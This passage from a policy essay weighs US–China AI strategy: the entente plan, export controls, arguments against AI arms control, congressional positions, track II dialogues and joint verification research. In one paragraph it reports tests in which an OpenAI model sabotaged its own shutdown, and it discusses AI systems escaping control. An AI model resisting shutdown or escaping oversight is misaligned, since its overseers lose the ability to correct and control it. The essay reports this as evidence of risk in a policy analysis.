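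The incidents of July 2026 showed that American companies have safety problems too. The published comparisons mostly measure how well models refuse malicious users, which is a different problem from how well companies keep their models contained.

Poor testing in China is also a reason for engagement. If Chinese laboratories lag in evaluating weapons risks, foreign experts can teach them something useful. Amodei seems to agree, since he told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

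### If nobody can control the winner's AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the entente strategy would fail to achieve even its own goals. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's politics. Like Brakel, he argues that a lead is useless if nobody can control the resulting system.

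Amodei answers that the lead provides time to solve this problem. He takes the risk seriously but is optimistic that developers can manage it through better training, tools for inspecting how models work, and regulation. The two men disagree partly about how long the work will take. A two-year lead is ample if the work takes six months, but if it takes ten years, no lead that Amodei thinks possible would be enough, because he expects export controls to work for only a few years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time needed, so it is hard to say how large a lead would be safe.

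Amodei has become more worried since he told Schneider that the arguments about danger were too weak to make two superpowers pause. By June 2026 he thought serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the cyber risks already present. He asked for American rules modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block a dangerous model. The international safety coordination he described was among coalition members, and he did not propose a matching agreement with China.

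### How the plan might look from Beijing

Amodei presents the coalition as a defence against authoritarian governments. International-relations scholars would see the risk of a security dilemma, in which one country's steps to protect itself look hostile to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe.

Chinese officials could read Amodei accurately and still feel threatened. In his 2024 essay, he calls for military superiority and for isolating "our worst adversaries". He also imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and making it impossible for dictators to block. In 2026 he wrote that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. The title *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* sounds sympathetic to the strategy, but it is close to how the Communist Party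 might describe the threat.

Aschenbrenner would at least promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei says that coalition members would keep full authority over their own affairs, but they would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The Party, which would have to decide whether to accept the offer, could lose from it even if China's people benefited.

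Amodei replies that holding back would not make anyone safer. If the two countries were level, he told Schneider, each would have every reason to keep pushing forward, and neither could risk being careful. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. A negotiated limit would be a third option, but Amodei has ruled out a general slowdown because he sees no way to enforce it.

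### Whether export controls backfire

Nvidia argues, with some justification, that every chip America refuses to sell creates demand for Huawei. The controls prompted the crash programme that Chan described, and according to Epoch AI they also push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips. Those developers' feedback could help Huawei improve its software, which is years behind Nvidia's.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that the gap in computing power seems to be widening anyway. Recent news supports the second point. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. When a company is already short of chips to sell, extra customers do little to help it make more.

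Progress on Chinese hardware is harder to judge. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the Chinese company Meituan has more recently claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese companies can already train large models without American hardware, though perhaps at greater cost.

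Controls might also damage talks. Chinese officials complained about them in Geneva before the first dialogue lapsed. But the agreement of September 2026 came while many of the controls were still in force, so they do not rule out talks. It is harder to know whether China would have offered more without them. Anthropic expects a strong lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but does not say what China would concede or how large the lead would have to be.

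### Who would spend the lead

Several American companies share the national lead over China, and they are also racing one another. If one of them slows down for six months, its American rivals can overtake it long before any Chinese company does.

Amodei's solution is regulation. He pointed out to Schneider that a single law can bind every American company, whereas no law binds both the United States and China. He also expects a lead to make such laws easier to pass, because opponents could no longer say that China would jump ahead. But in January 2026 he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic proposed, because there was so much money to be made. A longer lead would remove one argument against regulation, but the financial incentive to oppose it would remain. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether the Trump administration would put safety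 first also apply here.

Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 has a similar problem. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is still growing, and the government is encouraging companies to adopt AI faster. Anthropic says this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it does not describe any company slowing down to use it. Amodei's precautionary slowdown of September 2026 suggests, however, that at least one company will give up some time for safety.

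## Criticism of AI talks from Congress and national-security analysts

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a bargain with China eventually, but some national-security analysts oppose one at any stage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case for refusing in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

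### The argument against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey an AI treaty, but the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They think Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control partly for this reason, and partly because China is behind in both models and chips and so gains from anything that slows everyone else down.

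They also think nobody could check compliance. In their example, one model could write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in what the country possessed. They say inspections and ceilings would not work for computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They conclude that the United States should act alone, keeping chips, cloud services, software and expertise from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and developing AI as fast as it can.

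According to a note at the end, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section on the current state of AI, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. That section contains both the news and the argument about inspection, so much of the case depends on it. Claude's role is a reason to check the facts elsewhere, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that a slowdown helps whoever is behind if it takes the form of a ceiling, but a freeze would help China only if China cheated. Mahmood (2026) put Chinese models about seven months behind in his testimony to the House China committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. If both countries agreed on a ceiling at the current American level, China could reach it in seven months and the lead would be gone. If they instead stopped work and kept their word, China would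 still be seven months behind when they started again.

They take loss of control more seriously than their conclusion suggests. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and infer that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But keeping the technology from China would do nothing about an American system that escaped, and developing it as fast as possible would leave less time to prevent an escape.

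### Versailles, the Soviet Union and Atoms for Peace

One of Dodge and Hochberg's three historical examples is Germany after the First World War, which broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. The other countries knew but lacked the political will to respond. The example shows a problem with enforcement more than with inspection. An AI agreement would need a response that governments had settled in advance, such as the destruction of computing capacity in Kokotajlo's Plan A.

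The second example is the Soviet Union, which they say had an extremely poor record of keeping arms-control treaties. They add that a country that cheats keeps learning about the forbidden weapon, while one that complies does not. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their argument well, though they don't discuss it. The Soviet Union secretly built this huge programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections.

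Treaties with inspections worked better. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Russia did break that treaty, but about twenty years later, and the United States found out. The Soviet record is therefore a good reason to reject an AI treaty without inspections, but it doesn't show whether inspections could work for AI.

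The third example is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and training ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This example also counts against Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals to offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for its cooperation, because advanced AI is at least as hard to confine to peaceful uses as a reactor.

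### What an inspector could check

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires a good deal of inspection. They want to control cloud access and the restricted chips already in circulation, so American officials would have to know who holds the chips and who rents them. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers get around the present controls, and they treat this evasion as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. Yet they think better enforcement could make export controls effective for up to ten years.

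Critics could answer that enforcing export controls is different from verifying a treaty, because export controls depend on a few suppliers in friendly countries, while treaty inspectors would need access to sites inside China. The difference is real, but it does not show that nobody can inspect computing power.

Some China hawks in Congress already want chips to report their location. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has a bill that would require tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report any that were diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Industry groups object that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products. A tracker would also show only a chip's location, not what it was computing,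 and Huawei's chips would not carry one.

Checking how a country uses its chips is harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls the development of methods for this "nascent". The hardware would have to resist physical tampering, and inspectors might still need to spot-check chip shipments. Researchers are also working on ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on the data it declared. Mathematical proofs that a language model will behave as specified are much further off.

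Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, without China's help. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of enforcing a limit on very large training projects than a ban on possessing certain models, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Even a limit on training would need regular revision, since better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

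### Talks that set no limits

Most of Dodge and Hochberg's argument assumes an agreement with limits that China could evade. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 set no limits, and sharing warnings does not require an American laboratory to slow down.

The critics' fear of passing on technology does apply to talks, because people can give away secrets in a meeting. The difference between the two countries' legal systems could also matter. If American companies reported their accidents and Chinese companies did not, China would learn what American models could do and share nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should tell whom about it. Such an agreement would not force anyone to be honest, but it would make it easier to notice when a country failed to report an incident.

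Dodge and Hochberg could also argue that limits begin with talks. They regard China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write rules that suit Beijing. This is a good reason for American negotiators to be careful about what they sign, but a weaker reason to refuse to meet.

### What Congress has criticised

Congress has worried mostly about theft and chips. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department asking that the US AI Safety Institute test China's best models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for Chinese advances. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025) lists these requests, none of which concerns dialogue.

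At a hearing the next month, members asked whether safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, worried more about moving too slowly. He suspected that China was not having a similar conversation about the dangers, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

Chinese leaders and state media do discuss AI risk, which suggests that American negotiators would have more people to talk to than Mahnken's argument implies. Xi had already raised the subject with the Central Committee in 2024. Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the newsletter aisafetychina reports, the official People's Daily called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and a challenge for both countries. Still, the poor safety testing at Chinese laboratories suggests that this discussion has had limited effect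 on them.

The committee's April 2026 hearing was about stolen technology. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs another think tank, called computing power the "single most important input to winning", the South China Morning Post reports. A Democrat, André Carson, asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic with a model that could find weaknesses in critical software. Alperovitch replied that China already makes its researchers report such weaknesses to the government before publishing them. But another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, complained that the United States was abdicating its role in international bodies that oversee AI, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

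Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, came closest to giving a reason to avoid joint research. He testified that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, and he thinks this leaves many of those researchers little choice if Beijing asks for secrets. Chinese scientists at a track II meeting could face the same pressure, but they would learn only what the Americans chose to tell them, while an employee might be able to copy a model's weights. Mahmood proposed better security at laboratories and more money for government testing, not an end to talks.

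Track II itself seems to have drawn little criticism from Congress. Republicans have paid more attention to foreign money in American politics. Three members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI about foreign campaigns against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate similar claims about opposition to data centres, Fox News reports. In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and several colleagues asked the department to check whether AI advocacy groups were disclosing money linked to hostile governments. His office's *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy* adds that he has proposed making think tanks disclose large gifts from foreign governments and political parties.

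That proposal might not affect the best-known track II dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua, because a private charity, the Minderoo Foundation, pays for it. The foundation's founder, Andrew Forrest, is an Australian mining billionaire whose company sells most of its iron ore to China, so a critic could still question his interest in good relations with China. Brookings says it is committed to independence.

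Joint research may be more exposed to new restrictions than talks. The Wolf Amendment already bars NASA and researchers it funds from working bilaterally with Chinese institutions without special permission. In *US Lawmakers Demand NASA, FBI Probe into China-Linked Research Grants*, members of Congress question a 2024 study by Stanford and Chinese researchers that acknowledged NASA money. A similar rule for AI would stop much more than espionage. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been American AI safety researchers' largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

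### The parties in September 2026

On 18 September, before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats asked Trump to do more with China on AI safety, including shared red lines, a crisis channel and efforts to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties. They also all but explicitly endorsed engagement work by asking the government to help American and Chinese AI researchers talk to each other (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

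Five days later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They wanted technology to verify that each side was keeping the agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

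On the same day, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" by loosening chip controls. Democrats saw no conflict between demanding chip controls and demanding dialogue. Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, had told the April hearing that more powerful chips would decide the race, and in September he signed the House letter calling for dialogue.

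Prominent Republican criticism of the AI talks is hard to find. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively but insisted that the United States must keep its lead, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Democrats made the harshest attacks on the summit, mostly over trade and human rights. Party loyalty may explain some of this. A year earlier, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that China hawks in Congress raised concerns about chip sales but mostly did not challenge the president's deals. Republican silence is therefore weak evidence that hawks now trust the talks, and it might not last under a Democratic president.

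Support for AI talks has continued since the midterm elections. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in November that the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

### What track II has achieved

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Both sides have published reports and a glossary of AI terms. These results are modest for nearly seven years of work.

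The participants' most important claim is about nuclear weapons. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American side, says the two teams had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. Forrest went further and seemed to credit the glossary, published three months before the Lima meeting.

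The timing fits, but nobody has shown that the dialogue caused the agreement. The American government had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, so only China's acceptance needs explaining. Chinese experts may have helped persuade their government, or official negotiators may have secured China's acceptance without them.

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American participants who have worked in government, defended track II in Brookings' *From Geneva* (July 2026). Edelman said officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, but outside experts can do that work and test ideas that either government is free to disown. Hass described progress as "jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden steps forward. Neither gave an example of a policy the dialogue had changed.

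Hass also called the 2024 official talks "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. The Track II dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, so it either failed to prepare the officials or did not reach them. Xiao Qian, a leading Chinese participant, thinks the dialogue built understanding and trust among the experts, but she admits political tension limited its progress.

Some former American officials make a more hard-headed case for talks. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue gives "visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned learning China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Congress wants this kind of information too. The South China Morning Post reports that a draft House spending bill would have the State Department compare the two countries' approaches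 to AI safety.

But Chu's claim is also an assertion, since Chow quotes no example of anything useful that Americans learned. Chinese participants also have good reason to say little if their visitors are looking for weaknesses. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies declined to meet a delegation of congressional advisers that summer.

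### What rivals can study together

Information can leak in both directions. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, support track II talks on AI risk but warn that participants might reveal how to build more dangerous systems or how capable their country's systems already are.

Bucknall and colleagues examine the same problem for joint research. For four kinds of safety work, they ask whether a project would make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

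| Area | What partners would work on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about models, chips and data centres | A partner studies the other's hardware and security, or hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Shared procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents | A government bends the standards to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software and computing power for safety research | A partner uses them to build stronger or harmful systems |
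| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Techniques for getting the best performance from a model also make it more useful |

They consider verification and protocols the safer choices. Partners can develop verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for working on verification together during the Cold War, when they ran a joint experiment on ways to monitor nuclear tests.

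Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have a stake in cooperation, but their conclusions are cautious. They rate the risks by reasoning about each kind of work rather than measuring what past projects leaked, and they do not estimate the benefits.

One of the better arguments for engagement is that Chinese laboratories most need help testing whether their models could assist in making weapons, but those tests can reveal sensitive knowledge about the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on less sensitive tests, or on how to make any test reliable. For example, American experts could teach Chinese developers how to keep test questions out of a model's training data, and each country could keep its own weapons questions secret.
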